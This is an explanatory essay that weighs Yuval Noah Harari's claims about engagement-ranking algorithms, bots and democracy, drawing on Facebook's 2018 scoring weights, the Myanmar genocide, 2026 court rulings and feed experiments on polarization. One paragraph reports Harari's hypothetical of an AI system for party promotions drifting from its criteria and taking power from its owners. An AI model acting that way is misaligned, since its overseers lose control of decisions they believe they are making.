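# Yuval Noah Harari on social media algorithms, bots and the democratic conversation

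## Democracy as a conversation: Harari's warnings before Nexus, 2018 to 2023

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, best known for *Sapiens*, a history of the human species. He wrote his Oxford doctorate on the memoirs of Renaissance soldiers and has no background in computing, but much of his work since 2018 concerns how computing affects politics. In essays, interviews and the 2024 book *Nexus*, he argues that social media algorithms and bots (accounts or chat partners run by software) endanger what he calls the democratic conversation, the public exchange in which citizens talk, listen and settle common questions.

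Harari put the thesis most compactly in a September 2024 New York Times essay, *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?* He argues that democracy is a conversation whose survival depends on the available information technology. For most of history, no technology let millions of people discuss anything together, so democracy existed only in tribes and in city-states such as Athens and Rome, and any state that outgrew that size fell to authoritarian rule. Newspapers, the telegraph and radio then made large democracies feasible. He concludes that any major change in the technology is likely to bring political upheaval. He thinks this "partly explains" why Democrats and Republicans cannot agree on who won the 2020 election, and why politics has broken down in similar ways in countries including Brazil, Israel, France and the Philippines.

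He had made the historical argument at more length in January 2021, in *Two Million Years in Two Hours*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention. Its hosts were Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin, who works with Harris on the harms of social media. Harari told them that nobody should blame the kings of twelfth-century France for failing to found a democracy, because people there could not discuss war or economic policy with one another before decisions were made. He said a large democracy needs an educated public and a means of large-scale discussion. He added that having such means does not guarantee democracy, since the same technologies also made totalitarian rule possible by allowing rulers to collect and process reports on all their subjects, which a medieval king could not do.

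The dates only partly fit this story. Harari places the first large democracy, the United States, in the late eighteenth century. Europeans had been printing for more than three hundred years before that without founding a large democracy. This is consistent with Harari's claim, because he says only that the technology makes democracy possible. The telegraph came half a century after the United States was founded, and radio broadcasting began in the 1920s, so on his account newspapers and the post that carried them must have met the precondition on their own. But schooling and trade grew in the same period as newspapers, and history alone cannot show how much newspapers contributed.

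A different challenge comes from *The Dawn of Everything*, in which the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue against the idea that people lived in small egalitarian bands until farming led them irreversibly into hierarchy. Harari responded in a late-2022 interview, Next Big Idea Club's *UNSTOPPABLE US*. He called it the best book he had read that year and agreed that early societies varied widely, but asked for one example of a free society of hundreds of thousands or millions of people. Graeber and Wengrow offer Teotihuacan, an ancient Mexican city that in their view had no kings and gave its people public housing. Harari replied that scholars know little about its politics, and that the Soviet Union also had public housing and no king. His argument is stronger on the narrow point, because his premise concerns countries and even a self-governing Teotihuacan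 would have been one city.

The claim that this dependence puts democracy in danger is less secure. American democracy survived the arrival of radio and then television, both major changes. Harari partly concedes this. In the podcast he compared Washington in 1968, a year of riots and assassinations, with the quiet streets of Moscow, and pointed out that an observer would have wrongly bet on the Soviet Union. He said democracies look messy when new technology lets new voices in, but their flexibility saves them. If so, we should expect turmoil whenever the medium changes, and Harari needs a further argument to show that the present change is worse than the earlier ones.

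### How engagement ranking works

Harari also argues that software now determines what people in the conversation hear. A newspaper editor chooses the same front page for all readers, while a social media platform orders posts separately for each user. The large platforms have mostly used engagement ranking, which places posts higher the more likely the user is to click, react, comment, share or keep watching. *Facebook webinar re: January 2018 algorithm changes*, a set of notes from a briefing about news publishers, lists the steps. Facebook's system gathers the posts available to the user, collects facts about each (who posted it, when, what phone the user has), predicts how likely the user is to like, share or comment, and turns the predictions into a score.

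In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum. The system multiplies the predicted probability of each action by the number of points the company assigns to that action, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. The points are a human choice, and for one important case they are public. In early 2018 Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around a measure it called "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report on internal company documents, gave the values: one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, thirty for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same body of documents, added that a comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or so. (The two reports disagree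 about replies to event invitations, which earned thirty points in one and fifteen in the other.)

Take two posts competing for the top of one user's feed. The points below are Facebook's; the probabilities are invented for the example.

| Action | Points | Friend's holiday photo | Attack on a political party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% × 1 = 0.30 | 5% × 1 = 0.05 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 5% × 5 = 0.25 | 8% × 5 = 0.40 |
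| Reshare without text | 5 | 0% × 5 = 0 | 2% × 5 = 0.10 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% × 30 = 0.30 | 6% × 30 = 1.80 |
| Score | | 0.85 | 2.35 |

If every action earned one point, the photo would outscore the attack by 0.36 to 0.21. With Facebook's weights, the attack scores almost three times as high, and most of its total comes from a six percent chance of a comment. A kind comment and a furious one count the same. The ranking amplifies the attack if it places it higher than a neutral ordering, such as newest first, would.

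According to Metz, Facebook also multiplied the total by a figure for how close the people interacting were, using 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The political quarrel's score falls to about 1.18 among group members, which is still higher than the photo's, and to about 0.71 among strangers, which is lower. So the design did favour friends, as the company said it would, but not by enough to offset a large gap in comments. The actual system used many more factors. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of past documents, puts an average post at a few hundred points and the highest at a billion or more.

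The company had two reasons for the change. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said publicly that talking with friends was better for people than passive viewing. Internally, staff worried that likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017. They set the weights in just over a month, using a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries and experiments on how extra likes or comments affected how much people then posted.

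Within a year or so, staff were reporting side effects. One Polish party told Facebook's researchers that it had moved from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative, and blamed the new algorithm. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that divisive material was spreading while other content struggled. Both had reasons to blame Facebook, and BuzzFeed had lost 13 percent of its traffic in the first half of 2018. An internal test is stronger evidence. When engineers reduced the boost for civic and health posts likely to be reshared in long chains, less false content spread. Zuckerberg declined to extend that fix widely if it reduced engagement, though Facebook was already making such changes in a few countries, including Myanmar. In 2020 the company also planned to cut the angry emoji to zero points. Its spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change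 was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divides had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is fair, but the staff had made a smaller claim about how people behaved after the change.

### 2018: central databases and hackable voters

*Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), an essay in The Atlantic adapted from Harari's book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, describes democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. Harari argues that this concentration was a handicap in the twentieth century, because nobody could process all the information reaching the centre quickly enough, and that this is one reason the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States.

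He argued that machine learning could reverse the advantage because algorithms improve with more data. A government that ignores privacy and puts everything about a billion people into one database will end up with better algorithms than one that holds partial records on a million. His example is a state that orders all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and so gains a large lead in medical research. The example favors his argument, because researchers can check whether a gene predicts a disease, and more data helps them find out. It is much less clear that a bigger database would help a government decide which war to avoid, or that officials under a dictator would report their numbers honestly.

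The essay describes "hordes" of bots that press people's emotional buttons and sell them a politician or an ideology, but they do this on the orders of a human elite. Harari wrote that people should fear AI because it would probably always obey its masters. He called it debatable how far the new technologies had caused the current crisis of liberalism, and his fears were mostly about the future.

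The same year Nicholas Thompson, then editor in chief of WIRED, interviewed Harari and Harris together in *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*. Here Harari treated the individual voter as the weak point. He explained that hacking a human being means understanding what happens in the body, brain and mind well enough to predict what the person will do, and that someone who can predict a person's behaviour can usually manipulate it too. The hacker only needs to know the person better than they know themselves. Harari said he realised he was gay at 21, but an algorithm that followed his eyes on a beach could have worked it out when he was 14. A drinks company with that knowledge could have shown him an advertisement with a shirtless man, and he would have bought the drink believing he had chosen freely.

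Elections treat the voter's feelings as the final authority. If a government or a company can shape those feelings, Harari said, democracy becomes an "emotional puppet show". Harris connected this to social media, saying that the recommendation algorithm accounted for 70 percent of what people watched on YouTube. That figure doesn't measure whether the videos changed viewers' minds.

The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan attacked this part of Harari's work in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari*, published in Current Affairs in 2022. Harari had warned that a bracelet measuring temperature, blood pressure and heart rate could reveal what makes its wearer laugh or get angry. Narayanan answered that nobody can identify emotions from bodily signals without knowing the context, since an old enemy, a new lover and a cup of coffee can all make the heart pound. Algorithms are also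 poor at predicting social behaviour, such as whom a person will love or how well someone will do in a job, and people who believe otherwise may hand decisions to software that has not been shown to make them well.

The criticism seriously weakens Harari's 2018 argument but does much less damage to an argument about social media feeds. Platforms can rank posts by engagement without access to anyone's feelings, as long as they guess who will click somewhat better than chance over billions of posts. Narayanan agrees that platforms have helped to create echo chambers and political polarization, but follows the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff in blaming "surveillance capitalism", the business of watching people and influencing their behaviour for profit. Narayanan argues that Harari's talk of all-knowing algorithms makes a commercial choice look inevitable. Harari did say in the WIRED interview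 that nothing was inevitable and that people could design a different political and economic system. Still, he wrote much more about the amygdala than about advertising in his early essays.

### 2021 to 2023: the conversation itself

By the podcast of January 2021, recorded around the time of the attack on the US Capitol, Harari had reversed one of his 2018 conclusions. Dictatorships now seemed to him more exposed to algorithms than democracies, because AI, which his Atlantic essay had treated as an obedient tool, could take power from its owner. He imagined the Chinese Communist Party letting an AI system decide promotions among its millions of members. As the system learned, its criteria would drift, and the leadership would soon depend on officials it had not really chosen. The United States has no such single point of capture, because power is spread across counties, states and courts.

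When asked why strongmen had risen in so many countries at once, Harari suggested technology as a likely cause because it was what those countries had in common. He said that he had not done the research and had no data, and that "it's kind of a guess".

Nearly two years later, he made a fuller argument to the Next Big Idea Club. He said that American parties differed more on policy in the 1960s and there was more political violence, yet the losers accepted election results. If the disagreements are smaller now but the hatred is greater, he argued, the cause may be the technology people use to talk to each other. Democracy "in essence is a conversation", he said, and people locked in echo chambers can no longer hold it. Elon Musk had compared Twitter to a town square, but Harari thought it was closer to a gladiator arena, where abuse wins applause and the easiest way to get attention is to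 provoke hate, anger or fear.

The image of buttons dates from 2018, when Harari warned that bots would press them for a human elite. In the later version, the harm occurs in the public arena rather than in the minds of individual voters, and moderate people go unheard even if nobody has manipulated them. This version also assumes far less about what algorithms know. But the comparison with the 1960s rules out only one rival explanation, a widening gap over policy. It does not rule out economic change, partisan television or the conduct of politicians, and Harari himself said that he had no easy answer and that the matter still needed research.

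The release of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, in March 2023 gave Harari a new reason for alarm, because software could now write text as well as choose among things that people wrote. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, called language the operating system of human culture and warned of the political consequence: "when language itself is hacked, the conversation breaks down". Harari had earlier applied the word "hack" to voters' brains, and now applied it to the language they share. In a passage that Berkowitz (2023) quotes in *AI Devouring Human Culture*, the three also suggested that by 2028 humans might no longer run the US presidential race.

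Harari continued the argument alone in The Economist that April, in an essay titled *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation*. He asked readers to imagine AI tools mass-producing political content and fake news for the 2024 election. He also wrote that arguing with a bot is wasted effort because it has no opinion to change, and that the bot can use the exchange to sharpen its message.

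The economist Pierre Lemieux, in Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, took the danger seriously but thought that giving governments control of AI would make it worse. A reader commenting under the article objected that attention is scarce but political text is not, since millions of people write it for free every day, so the output of a hundred million bots would go mostly unread. This is a strong objection to Harari's forecast of mass-produced propaganda. It is weaker against his suggestion, in the same essay, that a bot might win a person's trust through an intimate relationship, because such a bot only needs the attention of that person.

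## Myanmar, 2012 to 2018: Facebook's role and what Harari concludes from it

In *Nexus*, Harari rests much of his case against engagement ranking on Myanmar. In 2017 the country's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Facebook has admitted that it did too little to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Harari goes further, arguing that the company's algorithms chose to promote hatred and so share the blame for what followed.

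### A country comes online

The persecution of the Rohingya began long before most people in Myanmar had heard of Facebook. The Rohingya come from Rakhine State, on the border with Bangladesh, in overwhelmingly Buddhist Myanmar. *Extreme Speech in Myanmar* (Lee, 2019) traces this history. Burma's first prime minister, U Nu, told radio listeners in 1954 that the Rohingya were one of the country's ethnic groups, with the same standing as the others. After a coup in 1962, military-led governments eroded their rights, denied that they were citizens and called them Bengalis, a label the Rohingya reject as a slur. They lost the vote before the 2015 election. By then, large numbers of refugees had already left after army operations in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s and after communal violence in 2012.

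Facebook then spread quickly. Before 2012, only North Korea had fewer mobile phones per head than Myanmar, and a SIM card cost thousands of dollars. After the government opened the market to foreign carriers, the price fell to as little as one dollar. Lee's figures put phone penetration above 50 percent by 2015 and above 90 percent by the end of 2016. Many people first saw the internet through an account that phone shop staff had set up for them, and Lee often met users who did not know anything existed online beyond their social media apps. But internet users were still a minority of the country's 51 million people. The New York Times put their number at 18 million in October 2018, in a report that appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar military were prime operatives behind systemic, highly secretive Facebook campaign*.

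Buddhist nationalists began using Facebook early. The best known was Wirathu, a monk from Mandalay who went to prison in 2003 for inciting violence against Muslims and was released under an amnesty in 2012. He preached that Muslims threatened the nation and urged Buddhists to boycott their shops. Anti-Muslim material also spread by video and by anonymous Bluetooth messages in cafes, as Kissane describes in *Meta in Myanmar, Part II*, but Facebook was on every phone. In July 2014 a viral post falsely blamed two Muslim men for the rape of a Buddhist girl in Mandalay. Deadly riots followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook.

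According to the Times, the army ran a secret campaign against the Rohingya on Facebook for about five years. Its staff set up pages that looked like ordinary news and celebrity pages, then used them to publish propaganda. They also used fake accounts with few followers to leave venomous comments under posts and help spread false stories from more popular accounts.

In August 2017 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked police and army posts in Rakhine. The army responded with what it called clearance operations. At least 10,000 people died and about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the World Court's 2026 judgment. On 1 September, during these operations, the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on his Facebook page that "our country has no Rohingya race". Facebook banned him in 2018,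 and he took power in a coup in 2021.

### Moderation, propaganda and recommendation

A UN fact-finding mission reported in August 2018, after interviewing 875 victims and witnesses. Irving's legal commentary *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) notes that the investigators named six military men among the perpetrators and also examined Facebook's role. They called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook's response "slow and ineffective". Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) recounts how the investigators experienced that response themselves. They repeatedly tried to report a post that called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for allegedly cooperating with the mission. The post drew more than 1,000 shares and many comments calling for the person's death.

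The mission did not measure how many people saw such posts or what the posts led them to do. It asked for an independent and thorough examination of that question, and regretted that Facebook could not supply data on hate speech for Myanmar. The word "significant" is therefore a judgment by investigators who had read the posts and talked to the victims.

The clearest failing was in moderation, finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules. Facebook staff admitted in mid-2014 that the company had only one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin. It claimed to have hired dozens more in mid-2018, after the killings. Refugees who later sued the company allege that its tool for reporting posts worked only in English. Facebook's removals could also be clumsy. In 2017 it was deleting posts that contained *kalar*, a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian descent. The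 same letters occur in harmless Burmese words, including the one for chickpea, and Facebook conceded that June that it was struggling to tell the uses apart.

In November 2018 Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from BSR, a nonprofit consultancy. BSR's staff had interviewed Facebook employees and people in Myanmar. The company agreed with BSR that "we weren't doing enough" to keep people from using the platform to sow division and incite violence. Much of BSR's advice concerned remedies for bad moderation, namely stricter enforcement of the rules and closer work with local groups.

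Even with more moderators, Facebook would have faced an organised opponent. The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which gathers evidence for courts, published an analysis of the army's network in March 2024. The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) quotes its conclusion that the military had spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya in a "systematic and coordinated" manner, through a secret network of pages. The analysis strengthened the evidence of the army's responsibility, since the Times had relied largely on unnamed sources.

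The state also published hostile coverage of the Rohingya in a newspaper it ran, the *Global New Light of Myanmar*. Lee studied the paper from just before and after the 2017 crisis began, and argues that its coverage made similar talk on social media acceptable and helped to excuse the abuses. He does not absolve Facebook, whose pursuit of market share he calls aggressive, but he thinks a narrow focus on platforms has drawn attention away from what officials themselves published. The newspaper appears in English, which few villagers in Rakhine read, so it is better evidence of the government's position than of what influenced the public.

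Lawfare's *Facebook's Role in the Genocide in Myanmar* argues that if soldiers were secretly spreading hatred on Facebook as part of an army campaign, the company also needed to find and close their accounts, which changing the ranking would not do. Critics had treated Facebook as a match or tinder in an explosive country, as if the hatred spread by itself.

Establishing what the algorithms added is much harder. Amnesty International makes the strongest claim, that Facebook's software "proactively amplified" incitement against the Rohingya. It relies heavily on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. Company researchers wrote in 2016 that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. In August 2019 an employee wrote of "compelling evidence" that recommendations and optimizing for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech and misinformation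 flourished. A memo from that December accepted that Facebook would never remove everything harmful, but urged colleagues to stop giving such posts "unnatural distribution".

These admissions are serious but general. The 2016 research concerned political groups in Germany. The 2019 documents date from two years after the attacks, when Facebook was using weights it had adopted in early 2018, which cannot explain the violence of 2017. But Facebook was ranking posts by engagement well before 2018, and the practice dates to 2009 according to the refugees' lawsuit.

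One piece of evidence from Myanmar predates the attacks. Facebook supported a local peace campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", by releasing stickers that users could post in reply to hateful posts. An activist who promoted the campaign told Amnesty that the algorithms counted each sticker as a sign that people enjoyed the post, and so showed the post to more people. A system that counts kind and furious comments the same would be expected to do this, but this is one outsider's account, and only Facebook had the data to check it. When Amnesty asked what the company had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms from amplifying hatred, Facebook, by then renamed Meta, replied that it could not discuss that period because of the lawsuits against it.

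### Harari on the algorithms as "kingmakers"

Harari begins with Facebook's 2018 admission about its role in Myanmar, which he says shifts most of the responsibility to users. In his view, the admission implies that the company at most failed to remove what users wrote, and it leaves out what the algorithms did. Monday Morning Memo reproduces the passage, from *Nexus*, in *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*.

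Harari contrasts Wirathu with another Buddhist, the abbot Vithuddha, who sheltered more than eight hundred Muslims in his monastery. When rioters surrounded it and demanded that he hand over the Muslims, he reminded the rioters of Buddhist teachings on compassion and told them they would have to kill him too. Harari writes that in the online contest for attention between men like these, "the algorithms were the kingmakers". He says they could have recommended religious talks about kindness, or cookery lessons, but "they decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories".

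According to Harari, Facebook's managers set the algorithms the goal of increasing engagement and never instructed them to spread hatred, but the algorithms learned by trial and error that outrage holds people's attention. He concludes that a decision made by no human helped cause mass violence. He considers this a turning point in history because a printing press or a radio set cannot choose what to spread.

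The contrast between the two monks is imperfect because the riot in Meiktila took place in March 2013, when few people in Myanmar owned a phone. Vithuddha's stand is therefore not an example of a message that lost out in a Facebook feed. The passage also gives no figures for how many people saw either man's words on Facebook.

In *Is now the most exciting point in human history?*, a review of *Nexus* in The Spectator, Ball (2024) objects that experts generally give Facebook a smaller part in the massacres than Harari does. He names none of these experts, but Lee's work on state media supports him, as do the expulsions of earlier decades. His more damaging objection is that Facebook's unwillingness to change its recommendation engine or hire enough moderators in places like Myanmar reflected human decisions.

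Harari could accept those facts and keep most of his claim. He would answer that people wrote the hateful posts and did the killing, but that the algorithms, in his words, "chose what to place at the top" of the news feed. Nobody at Facebook selected Wirathu's posts for promotion. The refugees' lawsuit is consistent with this, since it alleges that Facebook promoted whatever drew a reaction, everywhere, and does not allege any preference for anti-Rohingya posts.

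This answer works better for the period before activists from Myanmar began warning Facebook, when Harari can fairly say that nobody had chosen the outcome. The activists warned the company repeatedly between 2012 and 2017, and several travelled to its headquarters in California to tell staff that it risked contributing to a genocide. Managers who kept the design after those warnings, and certainly after the Mandalay riots of 2014, knew what it might do, even if they never looked at the posts. Ball seems right that the choice that mattered from then on was human.

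"Decided" is also too strong a word. Software that sorts posts by expected reactions would have put the talks about kindness first if users had reacted to them more. It did not weigh compassion against hatred, and some of the reactions it counted may have come from the army's fake accounts. Harari's argument still holds in a narrower form, which is that a company can let software select what millions of people read and get results that nobody at the company asked for. That is worrying even if no non-human intelligence is making decisions.

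Harari also needs to explain how a news feed could lead to a massacre. Soldiers carried out most of the violence in an organised military operation, and they would have had their orders whatever Facebook showed them. The feed could more plausibly have influenced the civilians who joined the attacks, and the wider public, which showed the Rohingya little sympathy.

Researchers have mostly studied what Facebook users said about the Rohingya. In *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation*, Schissler argues that they should also study "in-group policing", the pressure on members of the majority to support the persecution or at least keep quiet. The attack on the "national traitor" looks like an example. If such attacks frightened Buddhists who would otherwise have objected, Facebook could have done harm without persuading anyone to hate the Rohingya.

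This fits Harari's larger thesis about conversation better than his story of the two monks does. But Myanmar is an awkward test of that thesis, because it had hardly any democratic conversation for an algorithm to break. The army appointed a quarter of parliament, the Rohingya could not vote, and the press had been free of advance censorship only since 2012.

### What would separate amplification from hosting

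If Facebook merely hosted the hatred, people would have seen about as much of it in an unranked feed. Analysts could test this with Meta's logs by taking the posts available to each user in Myanmar in, say, 2016, putting them in newest-first order and counting how many people would have seen each one. If a hateful post actually reached 1,000 people and would have reached 400 in newest-first order, the ranking multiplied its audience by 2.5. Analysts could also use the logs to separate views by people who already followed a page from views by people to whom Facebook had recommended it.

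Such a replay would probably understate the effect, because it leaves out the further shares and comments that extra views bring. Randomly assigning whole towns to a newest-first feed would have been a better test. Assigning individuals would work less well, since their friends with ranked feeds would still share posts with them. Analysts would also have to remove reactions from the army's fake accounts to avoid mistaking them for the public's preferences.

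None of this would show that amplification caused violence. Researchers could test that by comparing districts that got mobile coverage early with similar ones that got it late, but any difference would reflect everything that came with a phone, including messages that no algorithm had ranked.

### The courts in 2026

Judges have now ruled twice on events in which Facebook had a part, and neither ruling settles what its algorithms did. On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide. It was the first time the court had found a state guilty of genocide, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). The Gambia had used the UN mechanism's analysis of the army's Facebook pages in its case, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's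 *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. The judges devoted eight paragraphs to what they called the "Facebook military network".

On the day of the judgment, Staschen (2026) counted 37 mentions of Facebook in it and concluded that the company's role had been central. But the sentence he quoted was about the army, which had "broadly spread hatred of the Rohingya" through its network. The judges considered hate speech as one factor from which they could infer that Myanmar intended to destroy the group. That makes it evidence of the army's intent, not of whether the posts moved readers to violence. The court also held, by 14 votes to one, that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. It could not rule on Meta's liability because only states can be parties before it.

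The refugees' claim against Meta failed in the United States before any court tested the facts. Two Rohingya women had sued on behalf of a larger group for at least $150 billion. The judges illustrated the theory behind the claim with two posts, a recipe for fish curry and a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. In their example, the false story draws angry comments, the software shows it to more people, and its author learns to write more stories like it and fewer recipes.

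In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* that Section 230 bars the claim. This 1996 law stops courts from treating an online company as the publisher of what its users write. Under the court's precedents, choosing which posts to show a user counts as publishing, even if the user never asked for them. All three judges thought those precedents had stretched the law too far, and two urged the full court to reconsider.

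The women asked for a rehearing by the full court, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). On 3 November a different Ninth Circuit panel applied the same rule to Instagram's recommendations in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a sex-trafficking case. The court therefore gave little weight to the distinction Harari draws between what users write and what an algorithm promotes, on which he bases a proposal for legal liability. Lawyers filed a parallel claim in the United Kingdom in December 2021. Refugees also asked Meta directly for $1 million to pay for education in the camps, and Meta refused.

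Hatred of the Rohingya has returned to Facebook and spread beyond Myanmar. In October 2026 attackers threw Molotov cocktails at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, after two clips on the platform appeared to show young Rohingya challenging Malays to a fight. Police believe the clips triggered the attack. Ashley Kinseth writes in *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (New Mandala, 2026) that the clips went viral during a months-long campaign of AI-generated videos that bots and fake accounts were promoting. One of the Rohingya men in the clips says someone misused his photograph to make them.

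## Outrage and bots: Harari's claims of 2024 and the experiments that test them

In 2024 Harari made two claims about how software damages political talk. The first is that algorithms learned that outrage holds attention, promoted it, and so left citizens unable to talk to each other. The second, mostly a forecast, is that bots will stop competing for people's attention and start competing for their affection.

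### The same breakdown in many countries

In a public discussion in October 2024, transcribed in Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari extended his argument about Facebook's algorithms in Myanmar to democracies in general. He knew that people also blame American society, economics or globalization for the state of American politics. But he argued that because Israel, France and Brazil have the same trouble, the cause must be something all these countries share, namely the technology.

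That reasoning only works if few countries have the technology without the breakdown. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, combined 149 surveys from twelve rich democracies over about four decades. They measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the others on a scale from 0 to 100. In the United States the gap grew from 27 points in 1978 to 56 in 2020, the steepest trend of the twelve. It also grew in France, at less than half the American rate, and in four other countries. It shrank in the remaining six, including Britain, Sweden and Japan.

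Much of that period came before social media, so the years after 2000 are a fairer test. They fit Harari's claim better, since polarization rose in ten of the twelve countries. The exceptions were Britain and Germany, where people use the same platforms as in the other ten. The economists also checked whether polarization had risen most where the share of people getting news online had risen most, and found a weak or negative relationship. Polarization among politicians tracked the trend much better. In their 2020 draft, which covered only nine countries, Boxell and colleagues had gone further and favoured causes distinctive to the United States, such as partisan cable news.

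Twelve countries are too few to rule much out, and reading news online is a poor measure of exposure to engagement ranking. The data also exclude Israel and Brazil. People can dislike the other party and still talk to its voters, so affective polarization is only a proxy for the breakdown Harari describes. But to argue that algorithms caused the breakdown because it happened in several countries, he has to explain Germany.

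### What the ranking selects

Researchers can more easily test whether engagement ranking favours outrage, because they can compare a ranked feed with a newest-first one. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed, then mixed the two sets and asked the user to rate every tweet.

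The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average). Among political tweets the difference was 0.75. Ranked tweets were also more hostile to the other political side, and readers felt somewhat worse about that side after reading them. This is good evidence that Twitter's ranking amplified anger beyond what people had chosen by following angry accounts.

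Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, but liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest-first ones. When the researchers re-sorted the tweets by what each user said they wanted to see, anger fell, but most of the drop in hostility was in hostility towards the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common, so users seem to want some of the outrage even when they think about it.

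The audit captured a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. It also leaves open whether outrage is the *most* engaging material, as Harari says. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first hundred posts in ranked and newest-first feeds on X, formerly Twitter, in 2023. Political posts made up about 50 percent of the ranked feed, compared with 47 percent of the newest-first feed. Ranking favored light material more, with posts from entertainment accounts making up 52 percent of the ranked feed, compared with 42 percent of the newest-first feed. The share from news organizations was lower in the ranked feed, at 11 percent compared with 27.

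In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report another awkward result. Political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that pattern holds generally, a ranking system could fill feeds with hostility simply by promoting political posts, since many of them are hostile. A third of the political posts these users saw were classed as hostile.

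### Whether the feed changes its readers

Piccardi and colleagues mainly wanted to know how hostile posts affect people. In the summer of 2024 they recruited 1,256 American X users, who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, among them hatred of the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Participants used X normally for three days. Over the next week, the extension moved hostile posts down in some feeds and added about eleven a day to others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

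People who saw fewer hostile posts warmed to the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more cooled by 2.5. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each shift equals about three years of change in Americans' feelings towards the other party. These figures are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 4 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry while scrolling, and those who saw more felt angrier, but the survey afterwards found no significant effect on emotions. The researchers measured feelings towards the other party only up to the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long that change lasted.

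This is evidence that hostile posts lead to hostile feelings, which Harari's argument requires. It does not show how much X's own ranking adds to those feelings, because the researchers chose which posts to move.

In the best-known test of a platform's real ranking, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move a random group of consenting users to newest-first feeds for three months. Their study, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, included more than 20,000 people on each of Facebook and Instagram. Those who lost the ranked feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw almost half as much uncivil content but more material from untrustworthy sources, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Neither their feelings about the other party nor their views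 on issues changed detectably. If outrage in the feed were driving Americans apart, one would expect halving the incivility to have some effect on these attitudes.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues later disputed what the trial had compared. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), they pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so for part of the trial the control group had a stricter algorithm than usual. Using separate data from Meta, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in this period. That undermines the finding that ranked feeds carry less misinformation than newest-first ones. The finding on polarization is less clearly affected, because the changes aimed at false news and the trial had been running for weeks before the election.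 But if the changes also made the ranked feed less inflammatory, the trial would have understated the harm of the normal one.

There are other reasons why Meta's trial might have missed an effect. Participants with newest-first feeds still read posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* makes a point about scale: three of the 2020 trials put the effect of changing the feed below 0.03 standard deviations, while American polarization has grown by about 1.1 over the decades. A trial lasting weeks on individual users can't tell us whether years of social media contributed a substantial part of that growth. (The same analysis adds that there are other grounds for doubting it.)

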